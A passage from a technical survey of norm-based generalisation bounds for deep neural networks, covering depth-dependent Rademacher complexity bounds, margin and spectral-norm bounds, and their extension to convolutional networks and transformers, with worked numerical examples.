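The factors ‖w_k‖² add up to at most M_j². The total is largest when the whole of M_j² goes to the neuron with the largest bracket, so

T_j = M_j sup |Σ ε_i σ(w·h_{j−1}(x_i))|,

with the supremum over unit vectors w and over the weights of the lower layers. The width has dropped out. Contraction with absolute values removes σ at the cost of a factor 2, and what remains is at most T_{j−1}. Hence

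E T_j ≤ 2 M_j E T_{j−1}.

Applying this to all D − 1 hidden layers leaves E T_0, the average length of the signed sum of the inputs, which is at most B√n. The result is

R̂_n(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) Π B/√n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this bound in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. Its factor of 2^(D-1), which later papers often quote as 2^D, is only 2 for two layers but 512 for ten, even if every M_j equals 1.

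The same paper covers a family of constraints that take the ℓp norm of the weights entering each neuron, then the ℓq norm of these values over the neurons of a layer. The bound does not depend on width when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1. The Frobenius norm, with p = q = 2, meets this condition with equality. Limiting the Euclidean norm of each neuron's weights separately corresponds to p = 2 and q = ∞, and adds a factor of √m for every hidden layer of width m. In a ten-layer network with hidden layers of width 1,024, these factors multiply to 3.5 × 10^13. Some dependence on width is unavoidable under this constraint, because from depth three onwards, sufficiently wide networks can fit every labelling of any number of points with outputs of size at least 1, however small the per-neuron limits are.

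Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights across all layers. If that sum is at most μ², the product Π of the layer norms is at most (μ²/D)^(D/2). Π reaches this maximum when the sum equals μ² and all layers have the same norm. Rescaling can always make the norms equal. For example, if the sum is 40 and there are ten layers, each layer can have a norm of 2, which gives Π = 1,024.

### Contraction inside an exponential

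Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir reduced the factor 2^(D−1) to roughly √D in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. They apply contraction inside the exponential exp(λz), for some λ > 0, so that the factor 2 stands outside it. The peeling step becomes

E exp(λ T_j) ≤ 2 E exp(λ M_j T_{j−1}).

Jensen's inequality brings the complexity into this form:

n R̂_n(F) = M_D E T_{D−1} ≤ (1/λ) log E exp(λ M_D T_{D−1}).

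Peeling off all the hidden layers gives

n R̂_n(F) ≤ (1/λ) log( 2^(D−1) E exp(λ Π T_0) ) = (D−1)(log 2)/λ + (1/λ) log E exp(λ Π T_0).

Each hidden layer now adds (log 2)/λ instead of doubling the bound. It remains to bound the last term. T_0 is the length of Σ ε_i x_i, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2B. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality bounds the expected exponential of such a quantity: for the deviation of ΠT_0 from its mean, it is at most exp(λ²Π²B²n/2). The mean itself is at most ΠB√n. Together,

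n R̂_n(F) ≤ ΠB√n + (D−1)(log 2)/λ + λΠ²B²n/2.

A small λ makes the middle term large. A large λ makes the last term large, because the exponential then gives great weight to the rare sign patterns for which the signed sum is long. The best compromise is λ = √(2(D−1) log 2)/(ΠB√n), and it yields

R̂_n(F) ≤ ( √(2 log 2 · (D−1)) + 1 ) ΠB/√n.

Golowich and colleagues state the bound with D in place of D − 1:

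R̂_n(F) ≤ ( √(2 log 2 · D) + 1 ) ΠB/√n.

For D = 1 the sharper form is exactly the linear bound. The argument also covers networks with several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss. Replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function ψ would require a bound on the expected value of ψ(ΠT_0), which is hard to obtain, so it is not an easy way to weaken the dependence on depth further.

### A ten-layer network

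Take D = 10, n = 50,000 and B = 1, and give every layer the same limit.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | Π | Bound with a factor 2 per hidden layer | Bound with √D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 14 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 132 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,345 | 22 |

With norms of 1 and a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the main theorem bounds the generalisation gap by 2 × 0.021 + 0.005, or about 0.048, with probability 95%. Ten layers and unlimited width add little to the bound for a linear model. Without the exponential function in the proof, the bound would be vacuous even here.

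The product of norms soon outweighs this gain. The complexity term reaches 1 when the layer norms reach 1.37. At norms of 2, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about nine billion examples.

Norms this small are also hard to reach, since the identity matrix of width 1,024 already has a Frobenius norm of 32.

### What the proof requires of the activation function

The proof uses positive homogeneity, the rescaling property of ReLU, only to move a layer's entire norm to a single neuron. Contraction just requires σ to be Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0.

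The step can fail for an activation that clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose there is one example, the layer below outputs the single number 1, and M_j = 10. One neuron with weight 10 outputs 1, so the layer's output has length 1. A hundred neurons with weight 1 each have the same Frobenius norm, but their output is a vector of a hundred ones, which has length 10. Spreading the norm across neurons therefore gives a longer output than concentrating it in one, and the identity for T_j no longer holds.

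For one hidden layer, Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Nathan Srebro avoid this in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They bound the complexity for any ρ-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0 by a constant times ρM_1M_2B(log n)^(3/2)/√n. This bound is also independent of the width, but its logarithmic factor is about 36 at n = 50,000.

A different norm removes the difficulty at any depth. Let M_j now limit the ℓ1 norm of every row of W_j, and let b limit the size of each of the d input coordinates. In the proof, the largest coordinate of a signed sum takes the place of its length. The largest coordinate always belongs to a single neuron, so nothing has to move between neurons and homogeneity plays no part. After peeling, the proof needs a bound on the largest of d signed sums of input coordinates, which adds log d to the depth term. Golowich and colleagues obtain

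R̂_n(F) ≤ 2Πb √( (D + 1 + log d)/n ).

Keeping the exact constants in the last step improves this to Πb√(2(D log 2 + log d)/n), which for D = 1 is the ℓ1 bound for linear models. With ten layers, 784 pixels between 0 and 1, n = 50,000 and Π = 1, the improved bound is 0.023.

Limiting the ℓ1 norm of each row suits layers with sparse connections. A layer that copies its input has row norms of 1 at any width. A neuron with 1,024 incoming weights of size 1/32 has ℓ1 norm 32, although its Euclidean norm is 1. Bartlett's 1996 theorem also limits the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's weights. With ten layers and a limit of 2 on every neuron, the factor from the weights is 2^55 in that theorem, leaving out its constant, and has since fallen to 2^10.

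Under this ℓ1 constraint, the bound has no depth factor if the activation is odd, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), as for tanh. Negating a neuron's incoming weights then negates its output, so the absolute value in the peeling step is redundant. Contraction without absolute values has no factor 2, and *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* proves the bound Πb√(2 log(2d)/n) for every depth. The factor 2 per layer thus comes from ReLU's lack of this symmetry. The same argument doesn't work for the Frobenius version, which also needs a homogeneous activation, because only linear functions are both odd and homogeneous.

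### Limits on both norms

The factor √D comes from the random fluctuations of the signed sum. The proof allows each flipped sign to change ΠT_0 by 2ΠB, as though every layer could stretch every example by its full Frobenius norm. But a layer stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, which can be smaller than its Frobenius norm. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) uses this difference.

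Let s_j ≤ M_j be a limit on the spectral norm of W_j. Then ‖h_j(x)‖ ≤ B s_1⋯s_j, and flipping one sign changes T_j by at most twice that amount. Sellke peels only as far as some intermediate layer j, uses the smaller fluctuations there, and then starts the argument afresh from layer j. Peeling k layers in this way gives

E T_{j+k} ≤ M_{j+1}⋯M_{j+k} ( E T_j + B s_1⋯s_j √(2 log 2 · kn) ).

Define κ_j = (s_1⋯s_j)/(M_1⋯M_j), with κ_0 = 1. Each block of layers now adds a term proportional to κ_j, the ratio at the layer where the block begins. With a good choice of blocks, Sellke arrives at

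R̂_n(F) ≤ 15 (ΠB/√n) √( κ_0 + κ_1 + ⋯ + κ_{D−1} ).

The sum is at most D, so this bound is at most a constant factor worse than the √D bound. If every spectral norm is half the Frobenius norm, the sum is less than 2 at any depth, so the bound has no explicit depth factor. The depth factor remains only if nearly all the early layers have almost equal spectral and Frobenius norms, which means their matrices are close to rank one.

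The constant 15 is large, however. In the example with the ratio one half, the bound is 21.2 ΠB/√n, which is smaller than the √D bound, (√(2 log 2 · D) + 1) ΠB/√n, only beyond about 295 layers. Much of the factor 21.2 is slack in the constants. Summing the displayed inequality over blocks of two layers, without rounding up, gives about 3.2 ΠB/√n, which is already smaller than the √D bound at ten layers.

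The table lists the bounds for this example as multiples of ΠB/√n, with n = 50,000. The last column gives the largest possible output of any network in the class, B s_1⋯s_D, in the same units.

| Depth | √D bound | Sellke's bound | Sellke's argument with exact constants | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 2 × 10^−28 |
| 300 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 1 × 10^−88 |

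The average of ε_i f(x_i) can't exceed the largest output in absolute value, so the last column also bounds the complexity. It is by far the smallest in every row. The refinement removes √D in a case where the norms already force the outputs to be tiny compared with Π.

This limitation applies generally to bounds proportional to ΠB/√n. They are smaller than the size of the outputs only if the ratio of Π to s_1⋯s_D is less than a factor of order √n. For ten layers and n = 50,000, the √D bound is that small only if the ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm has a geometric mean across layers below 1.47. For 100 layers, the mean must be below 1.03.

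### Bounds without any depth factor

For some classes, the complexity depends on depth only through ΠB, the product of the layer norm bounds. One example is the class of ReLU networks with one neuron in each hidden layer and positive weights above the first layer. Because ReLU is homogeneous, such a network computes a multiple of σ(w·x) whatever its depth, so the complexity is of order ΠB/√n. The √D bound still grows with depth when ΠB is fixed.

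Golowich and colleagues show that something similar holds much more widely. They start from the fact that a deep network must have a layer close to rank one if the product of its layers' Frobenius norms is bounded and its output is not negligible. For example, if every layer is a diagonal matrix with two entries of 1/√2 and zeros elsewhere, each layer has Frobenius norm 1, but ten layers shrink the input by a factor of 32. If each layer instead has a single entry of 1, always in the same position, that coordinate of the input passes through unchanged.

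Suppose that the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ for every network in the class. The ratios ‖W_j‖_F/‖W_j‖_2 are all at least 1 and their product is at most Π/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio no larger than (Π/Γ)^(1/r). A ratio near 1 means that the matrix is close to rank one.

For large r, replacing this matrix with a rank-one matrix that keeps only its strongest direction changes the output by at most about √(2 log(Π/Γ)/r) times B‖W_1‖_2⋯‖W_D‖_2. For Π/Γ = 1,000, this factor is about 0.37 at r = 100 and 0.037 at r = 10,000, so the approximation improves slowly as r grows.

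A rank-one layer passes on a single number. Everything above it, however many layers there are, is a Lipschitz function of that number. The Lipschitz functions on an interval form a small class, because the logarithm of their covering number at scale u grows only like 1/u. Dudley's integral shows that composing them with a class adds a term of order 1/√n and multiplies the complexity by at most a constant and a factor (log n)^(3/2). The network therefore has roughly the complexity of its first r layers, which is proportional to √(r/n), plus the approximation error, which is proportional to 1/√r. Increasing r raises one and lowers the other. They balance when r is near √n, and both are then of order n^(−1/4). Up to a constant, the result is

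R̂_n(F) ≤ ΠB · min{ (log n)^(3/4) √(log(Π/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(D/n) },

where a logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

The expression on the left of the minimum contains neither depth nor width, but it decreases more slowly with n, so halving it takes sixteen times as many examples instead of four. At n = 50,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.067 and n^(−1/2) is 0.0045. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the depth-free expression is smaller only beyond 224 layers. Including the factor (log n)^(3/4) raises this threshold to about 8,000 layers.

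It also requires Π to stay bounded as the network deepens. Golowich and colleagues call this assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since the bound grows like 2^D when each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2.

Explicit depth factors still appear in recent bounds. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), the factor is in almost all cases at most of order √D or D, up to logarithms, depending on one constant. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) discusses a bound for layers of limited rank that avoids logarithms in the complexity but has a constant that is exponential in depth. The researchers who proved it conjecture that a more careful analysis would remove the exponential.

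### Why the product of norms stays

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that any upper bound on the complexity of these classes must grow at least in proportion to the product of spectral norms. They take the pair of neurons that computes a linear function a·x and extend it to any depth. The middle layers copy the two neurons' values, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The first layer has spectral norm √2‖a‖, the last √2, and the others 1, so the product is 2‖a‖. A class that limits the product of spectral norms to r therefore contains every linear function with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2. If all inputs have length B, the class's complexity is at least 0.35 rB/√n, by the lower bound for linear models.

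For Frobenius norms, networks with one neuron per layer are enough to give the same lower bound. Such a network can compute Πσ(w·x) for any unit vector w. The linear functions Πw·x have at most twice the complexity of these functions, so the class has complexity at least 0.35 ΠB/√n. For D = 10 the √D bound is 4.7 ΠB/√n, about 13 times as large. In the example with layer norms of 2, the true complexity is between 1.6 and 22 if all inputs have length 1, so a sharper proof could not bring the bound below 1.6.

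Large outputs account for part of this lower bound, and they matter less when the loss is bounded. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* points out that the complexity of linear functions grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector in any dimension, but that they can fit arbitrary labels with a given margin on at most about d points. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* gives stronger evidence, using networks that fit every labelling of the N = 2^d input vectors with entries ±1. Each input has its own hidden neuron, which is active on that input alone and whose outgoing weight is the desired label, +1 or −1. The product of the Frobenius norms is at most N log₂ N. For 128 points it is about 840, and a class with that limit can fit all 2^128 labellings with outputs of size 1. The number of examples that such classes require therefore grows at least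 like Π, up to a logarithm, whereas the upper bounds require a number proportional to Π².

### Spectral norms alone leave a factor √m

Spectral norms can be much smaller than Frobenius norms, so a bound that required limits only on spectral norms would be a large improvement. Golowich and colleagues show that such limits are not enough. In their example, the inputs are the m coordinate vectors multiplied by B, with n/m copies of each. The first weight matrix is diagonal, and the activation function returns the largest coordinate. Each input type therefore has its own weight, which can be set after the random signs are drawn. The weight is the largest permitted value if the signs for that type add up to a positive number, and zero otherwise.

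A spectral norm limit of 1 allows all m weights to equal 1. Each type then contributes about 0.4√(n/m) to the signed sum, so the complexity is about 0.4B√(m/n). Under a Frobenius norm limit of 1, m equal weights can be at most 1/√m each, and the same choice gives about 0.4B/√n. At a width of 1,024, the complexity under the spectral limit is 32 times larger.

The construction leaves the question open for ReLU networks, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and this activation function does not. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro settle the case of one hidden layer in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. If the incoming weight matrix has spectral norm at most s and the outgoing weights have length at most A, then in sufficiently high input dimension the networks can fit, with margin γ, every labelling of some set of points whose size is proportional to (AsB/γ)² m. The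 number of examples needed to learn the class therefore grows in proportion to the width m.

The effect comes from the kink of ReLU at zero. An m-by-m matrix whose entries are +1/√m or −1/√m at random has a spectral norm of about 2 when m is large, because the signs cancel in every direction. Replacing the entries by their absolute values removes the cancellation and raises the norm to √m. ReLU(a) is the average of a and |a|, so applying it to each entry of such a matrix of width 1,024 raises the norm from about 2 to at least 15. The same paper proves that for sufficiently smooth activations, such as polynomials or the error function, limiting the spectral norm does give a bound independent of width.

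One bound for ReLU networks depends on the weights only through the layers' spectral norms s_1, …, s_D. Every network in the class is Lipschitz with constant s_1⋯s_D, so the complexity of the class is at most that of all functions with this Lipschitz constant, which is of order B s_1⋯s_D / n^(1/d). For d = 784 input coordinates and n = 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so the sample size reduces the bound by little more than one per cent.

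### The worst function and the trained one

These lower bounds concern the worst function in a class. A network fitted to real labels belongs to the same class if its norms are within the limits, but the theorems do not imply that its generalisation gap is large.

Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,024, and its inputs have non-negative coordinates and length at most 1. Its first nine weight matrices are identity matrices and its last is a row w of length 1. The network computes w·x, so its generalisation gap on every sample is the same as that of the linear model w·x. The class of linear models with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 has complexity at most 0.0045 for n = 50,000. For the ten-layer network, Π = 32^9, or 3.5 × 10^13, and the √D bound for the class with these norms is about 7 × 10^11. The lower bound confirms that this class has very high complexity when the inputs have length 1.

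## How does a bound on a class become a guarantee for one trained classifier?

The bounds so far limit the complexity of the real-valued outputs of all networks whose norms stay below limits chosen before training. A user wants to bound the error rate of one trained network. The error rate is measured with the 0–1 loss, which is not Lipschitz, so contraction can't turn a bound on outputs into a bound on errors. A loss that also counts correct predictions with small margins as partial errors is Lipschitz, so contraction applies to it. Training also doesn't keep the norms below preset limits. A union bound over many classes of networks, each with different norm limits, removes the need to know the norms in advance.

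### The ramp loss

For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output a, the margin is u = ya. It is positive when the output has the right sign. The ramp loss with parameter γ > 0 is

ramp_γ(u) = 1 if u ≤ 0, 1 − u/γ if 0 < u < γ, and 0 if u ≥ γ.

Its slope never exceeds 1/γ in size, so it is 1/γ-Lipschitz. It is never below the 0–1 loss, and never above a loss that charges 1 for every margin below γ. Apply the main theorem to the ramp loss and use contraction to remove it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

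error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ) R_n(F) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved this by the same steps in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* (2002). Their constant is 4 instead of 2 because they used the version of the contraction inequality with absolute values. For networks in which the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's weights is at most A, they replaced Bartlett's factor A^(D(D+1)/2)/γ^D with A^D/γ. In a ten-layer network, halving γ multiplies Bartlett's factor by 1,024 and theirs by 2.

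They also show that the factor 1/γ can't be improved. In a slightly adapted version of their example, every input has the label +1 and is an infinite list of coordinates, where the k-th coordinate is a random sign divided by √(2 log(k+1)). The class has one function for each coordinate, which returns that coordinate. Each function has an error rate of 1/2, and the complexity of the class is of order 1/√n. It is more likely than not that at least one of the first 2^n coordinates is positive on all n training examples, and the size of that coordinate is at least about 0.85/√n. If γ is set to that size, the corresponding function has no training margin below γ, yet its error rate is 1/2. The term R_n(F)/γ is then a constant, as it must be for the bound to cover that error rate. If √γ replaced γ, the term would shrink like n^(−1/4) and the theorem would be false.

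With a larger γ, the complexity term is smaller but more training examples count as errors. The example below uses the linear class with M = 10, B = 1 and n = 10,000, whose complexity is at most 0.1, and a hypothetical trained classifier with the margins shown.

| γ | Share of margins below γ | Complexity term | Bound on the error rate (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.00 | vacuous |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
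| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

For networks that fit all their training data, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) sets γ to the smallest training margin, so no training example has a margin below γ. This choice gives the worst bound in the table because a few examples with tiny margins determine its value.

### Choosing the margin after training

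The theorem holds for a γ fixed before seeing the data, so nobody may simply pick the best row of the table. Koltchinskii and Panchenko apply it to every γ_k = 2^(−k) at once and give the k-th margin a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/k². Any γ between 0 and 1 has a grid point below it that is at least half as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F and every γ in (0, 1] then satisfy

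error rate ≤ (share of margins below γ) + (4/γ) R_n(F) + √( log log₂(2/γ) / n ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At n = 10,000, the double logarithm adds only 0.012 to the bound for γ = 0.1 and 0.015 for γ = 0.001. The factor of up to 2 in the complexity term increases the bound more. In the example, dividing all outputs by 10 brings them into the range from −1 to 1 and turns γ = 2 into 0.2. The nearest grid point below 0.2 is 0.125, and the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.26. A finer grid replaces the 2 with any constant above 1 but slightly increases the logarithmic term.

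### One grid for norms and margins

The same technique handles the norms. Suppose the Frobenius norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices have product Π. Dividing the last weight matrix by γ turns a margin of γ into a margin of 1 and the product into Π/γ, so only the ratio Π/γ matters. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, let F_k contain all depth-D networks whose norms have product at most 2^k. Rescaling the layers can make their norms equal without changing the function, so the √D bound covers F_k. We assign F_k a share δ/(k(k+1)) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ because 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), which makes the sum telescope.

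After training, the user computes Π, chooses any γ, and finds the smallest k with 2^k ≥ Π/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the network and γ,

error rate ≤ (share of margins below γ) + 2( √(2 log 2 · D) + 1 ) 2^k B/√n + √( log(k(k+1)/δ) / (2n) ).

For Π/γ = 1,000, k is 10, and at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term rises from 0.0055 to 0.0088. When Π/γ is above 1, rounding it up to a power of 2 at most doubles the middle term. The guarantee now depends on the trained network's norms and margins, so two networks of the same architecture can receive very different bounds.

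### Why the margin needs a scale

Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network multiplies all outputs and margins by 1,024 without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that a bound must divide the margin by the network's scale. It considers an unnormalised term of order BD√m/(γ√n), which is 1.4/γ when D = 10, m = 1,024, n = 50,000 and B = 1. If the smallest training margin is 1, doubling the weights once reduces the term from 1.4 to 0.0014, and doubling them again reduces it to about one millionth. A network that had memorised random labels for ten classes would then have a guarantee of almost no errors, although its true error rate is 90%. The product of the layers' norms, Π, also grows by a factor of 1,024 with each doubling, so Π/γ stays the same.

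### The spectral margin bound

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett and colleagues measure the scale by spectral norms and allow any number of classes. The margin is now the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If every score moves by at most t, the margin moves by at most 2t, so the ramp loss is 2/γ-Lipschitz in the scores.

Let s_j be the spectral norm of W_j. For each layer, choose a reference matrix U_j before seeing the data. Let g_j be the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_j − U_j, which adds up how far each neuron's incoming weights lie from the reference. The spectral complexity is

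R = s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_D · ( Σ_j (g_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

error rate ≤ (share of margins below γ) + B R/(γ√n) + √( log(1/δ) / n ).

For other activations with σ(0) = 0, each layer's Lipschitz constant multiplies R. The width appears only inside a logarithm, and the number of classes does not appear explicitly.

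With U_j = 0, g_j is the sum of the row lengths. The researchers suggest setting U_j to the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. U_j can also be the random matrix from which training starts, which helps if training changes the weights only a little.

### The proof: cover each layer, then combine

The n inputs are the rows of a matrix X, whose Frobenius norm ‖X‖ is at most B√n. If a layer has U = 0 and row lengths adding up to at most g, its outputs on the whole sample are a weighted average of 2dm simple matrices. Each simple matrix is the result of feeding one of the layer's d input coordinates, with a plus or minus sign, to one of its m neurons, scaled to have norm g‖X‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights in this average add up to at most 1.

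Now draw q of the simple matrices at random, with probabilities equal to these weights. The average of the draws misses the layer's true output by an expected squared distance of at most g²‖X‖²/q, so some choice of q matrices is at least that accurate. There are at most (2dm)^q choices. Setting q = g²‖X‖²/u² gives a cover at scale u whose size has logarithm about

(g²‖X‖²/u²) log(2dm).

This argument is due to Bernard Maurey. A non-zero reference matrix shifts all the outputs by the same amount and leaves the size of the cover unchanged.

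For a deep network, the researchers cover the first layer's outputs, pass each element of the cover through the activation, cover the second layer's outputs for each of them, and so on. The sizes of the covers multiply. If layer j adds an error u_j, later layers stretch this error by at most s_{j+1}⋯s_D, so the total error is at most Σ u_j s_{j+1}⋯s_D. The inputs to layer j have norm at most ‖X‖ s_1⋯s_{j−1}. The proof then divides the total error u among the layers so as to make the cover as small as possible. The best division gives layer j a share proportional to (g_j/s_j)^(2/3), which is where the unusual exponents in R come from. The logarithm of the total cover size is at most

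‖X‖² R² log(2m²) / u²,

where m is the largest dimension of any layer, and Dudley's integral turns this into a bound on the complexity of the ramp loss class.

Covering a whole layer at once avoids the factor of √K that comes from treating the K outputs separately. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether a proof without covering numbers is possible.

The last step is a union bound over grids for the margin, the norm of the data, and two norms per layer, which makes 22 grids for ten layers. This loosens the bound more than the single grid for Π/γ does. With n = 50,000, γ = 1, and ten layers where every s_j = 1 and g_j is 1,024 for the first nine and 1 for the last, the confidence term rises from 0.016 to 0.15, and the main term becomes nearly five times as large. Balancing the layers first would reduce the increase, but it also changes the distances to the reference matrices.

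### A comparison with the Frobenius bound

The earlier ten-layer network of width 1,024 has identities as its first nine matrices and a row of length 1 as its last, so all its spectral norms are 1. With zero references, g_j is 1,024 for the first nine layers and R is about 27,700, compared with Π = 3.5 × 10^13. Changing the first nine references to identities reduces R to 1.

The table gives the complexity term of each margin bound, using the published constants, for γ = 1, B = 1, n = 50,000 and norm limits fixed in advance. In the second network, all nine matrices have a 1 in the same position and zeros elsewhere.

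| First nine matrices | Frobenius bound | Spectral bound, U_j = 0 | Spectral bound, U_j = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.5 × 10^12 | 3.7 × 10^5 | 13 |
| A single entry of 1 | 0.042 | 420 | 3.7 × 10^5 |

The spectral-norm bound is better when the layers preserve many directions of their input, and the Frobenius-norm bound is better when they preserve only one. Constants and logarithms multiply the spectral bound's BR/(γ√n) by about 3,000 here, so even with R = 1 the resulting term falls below 1 only with more than about 22 million examples.

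*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* describes an intermediate case, in which every weight matrix has rank r and its r nonzero singular values all equal 1. The Frobenius bound then requires a number of examples that grows like r^D. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10^10 for r = 10 and ten layers, while the spectral bound with zero reference matrices requires at most D³mr, or about 10^7 at a width of m = 1,024.

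Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues soon derived a similar bound by another method, with √m times the Frobenius norm in place of the sum of row lengths. Bartlett and colleagues show that this bound never improves on their own.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested the bound by training AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the original labels and with random ones. They used stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the excess risk (test error minus training error) and was larger for random labels. The Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the excess risk.

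The product of norms kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. At the end of training, the distributions of the margins alone looked similar for true and random labels. After division by R‖X‖/n, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller.

The normalised margins also reflected how hard the datasets are to classify. They were far larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most methods classify with about 1% error, than for CIFAR-10. With random labels, MNIST's margins fell below CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-100, which has the same images as CIFAR-10 in this comparison but 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which is consistent with its large test error. Weight decay barely changed the margin distributions.

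The experiments support R/γ as a measure of how hard a learning task is, but they don't test the size of the bound. Bartlett and colleagues compare the shapes of margin distributions and scale the curves for plotting, so a bound thousands of times too large would produce the same figures. The theorem also takes the margins as given, and they leave open why gradient descent should find networks with large normalised margins.

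### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Written as an ordinary matrix, the layer has one row for each position, and every row contains the same weights. If a single filter of Euclidean length 1 is applied at 1,024 positions, the row lengths sum to 1,024, although the layer has only one filter to learn.

*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) counts each filter only once by treating each patch of each image as a separate input to a linear classifier. This works because a cover that controls the largest error over all patches grows only logarithmically with their number. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) also accounts for shared weights, and compares its bounds with measured generalisation gaps on CIFAR-10. According to *Norm-based Generalization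 Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), bounds that count the parameters of convolutional networks are typically still vacuous by several orders of magnitude. That paper examines whether weight sharing is needed at all, and relies instead on each neuron having few inputs.

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) extended the method of peeling layers inside an exponential to convolutions over time. The resulting bound counts each filter once and has a factor of √D for depth D.

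*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* combines norms with parameter counting. The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold on its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The part above the threshold has low rank, and therefore few parameters, and the rest has a small Frobenius norm. The resulting bound depends on Σ σ_i^p, where the σ_i are the singular values of a layer. This sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. A union bound lets the user choose p for each layer after training. At p = 0 the product of spectral norms appears only inside logarithms.

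A convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has about 590,000 weights. If its weight matrix has rank 20, it contributes to the bound like a layer with 51,200 weights. The bounds are still described as vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

### Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, each represented by a vector. Its attention layers multiply every vector in the sequence by a weight matrix, then replace each one with a weighted average of all the results. The averaging weights depend on the input and add up to 1, so averaging cannot produce a vector longer than the longest one it combines, which is why the number of tokens need not matter much.

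*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) reviews two earlier norm-based bounds. The 2022 bound depends only logarithmically on sequence length, and the 2024 bound does not depend on it at all. Both contain a factor C^D, where D is the number of layers and C reflects how much one layer can amplify an error. Sakai and Imaizumi apply the splitting of singular values to transformers and choose p after training. If all matrices have rank at most r, their leading factor is √(rDm), which is smaller than that of the 2022 bound under the same limits by a factor of C^D·D, or 49,152 for C = 2 and D = 12.

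Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors of both bounds for small released versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The factor in their bound grew more slowly with depth and width than the factor in the older one. Setting p = 0 gave the smallest factor for every matrix in every model, so the gain came from counting the parameters of low-rank matrices. This is partly because BERT's design limits its attention matrices to rank 64. At rank 64, with twelve layers and a width of 768, the leading factor is 768, so even without its constants and logarithms the bound could fall below 1 only with more than about 590,000 training sequences. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale, and their theorem omits residual connections and multiple attention heads.

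In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) bound how far a trained transformer falls short of the best one in its class, at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. They use an offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a multiple of f(x_i)² inside the supremum to penalise functions with large values. Their assumptions allow the absolute loss |a − y|, for which the 1/n rate can't hold in general. If all inputs are identical and one of the labels +1 and −1 is more common by a margin of order 1/√n, the less common label overall is often the majority in a sample of n examples. A transformer trained on such a sample can then fall short by order 1/√n.

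Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, return to the VC dimension, which involves neither norms nor margins. They study how the number of examples needed depends on sequence length under hard attention, in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring position. Earlier length-independent results relied on limits on the weights.

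## How far are the bounds from the errors of trained networks?

Researchers can compute a margin bound for any trained network and compare it with the network's test error. A 2016 experiment ruled out the simplest alternative, a bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. The table gives their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

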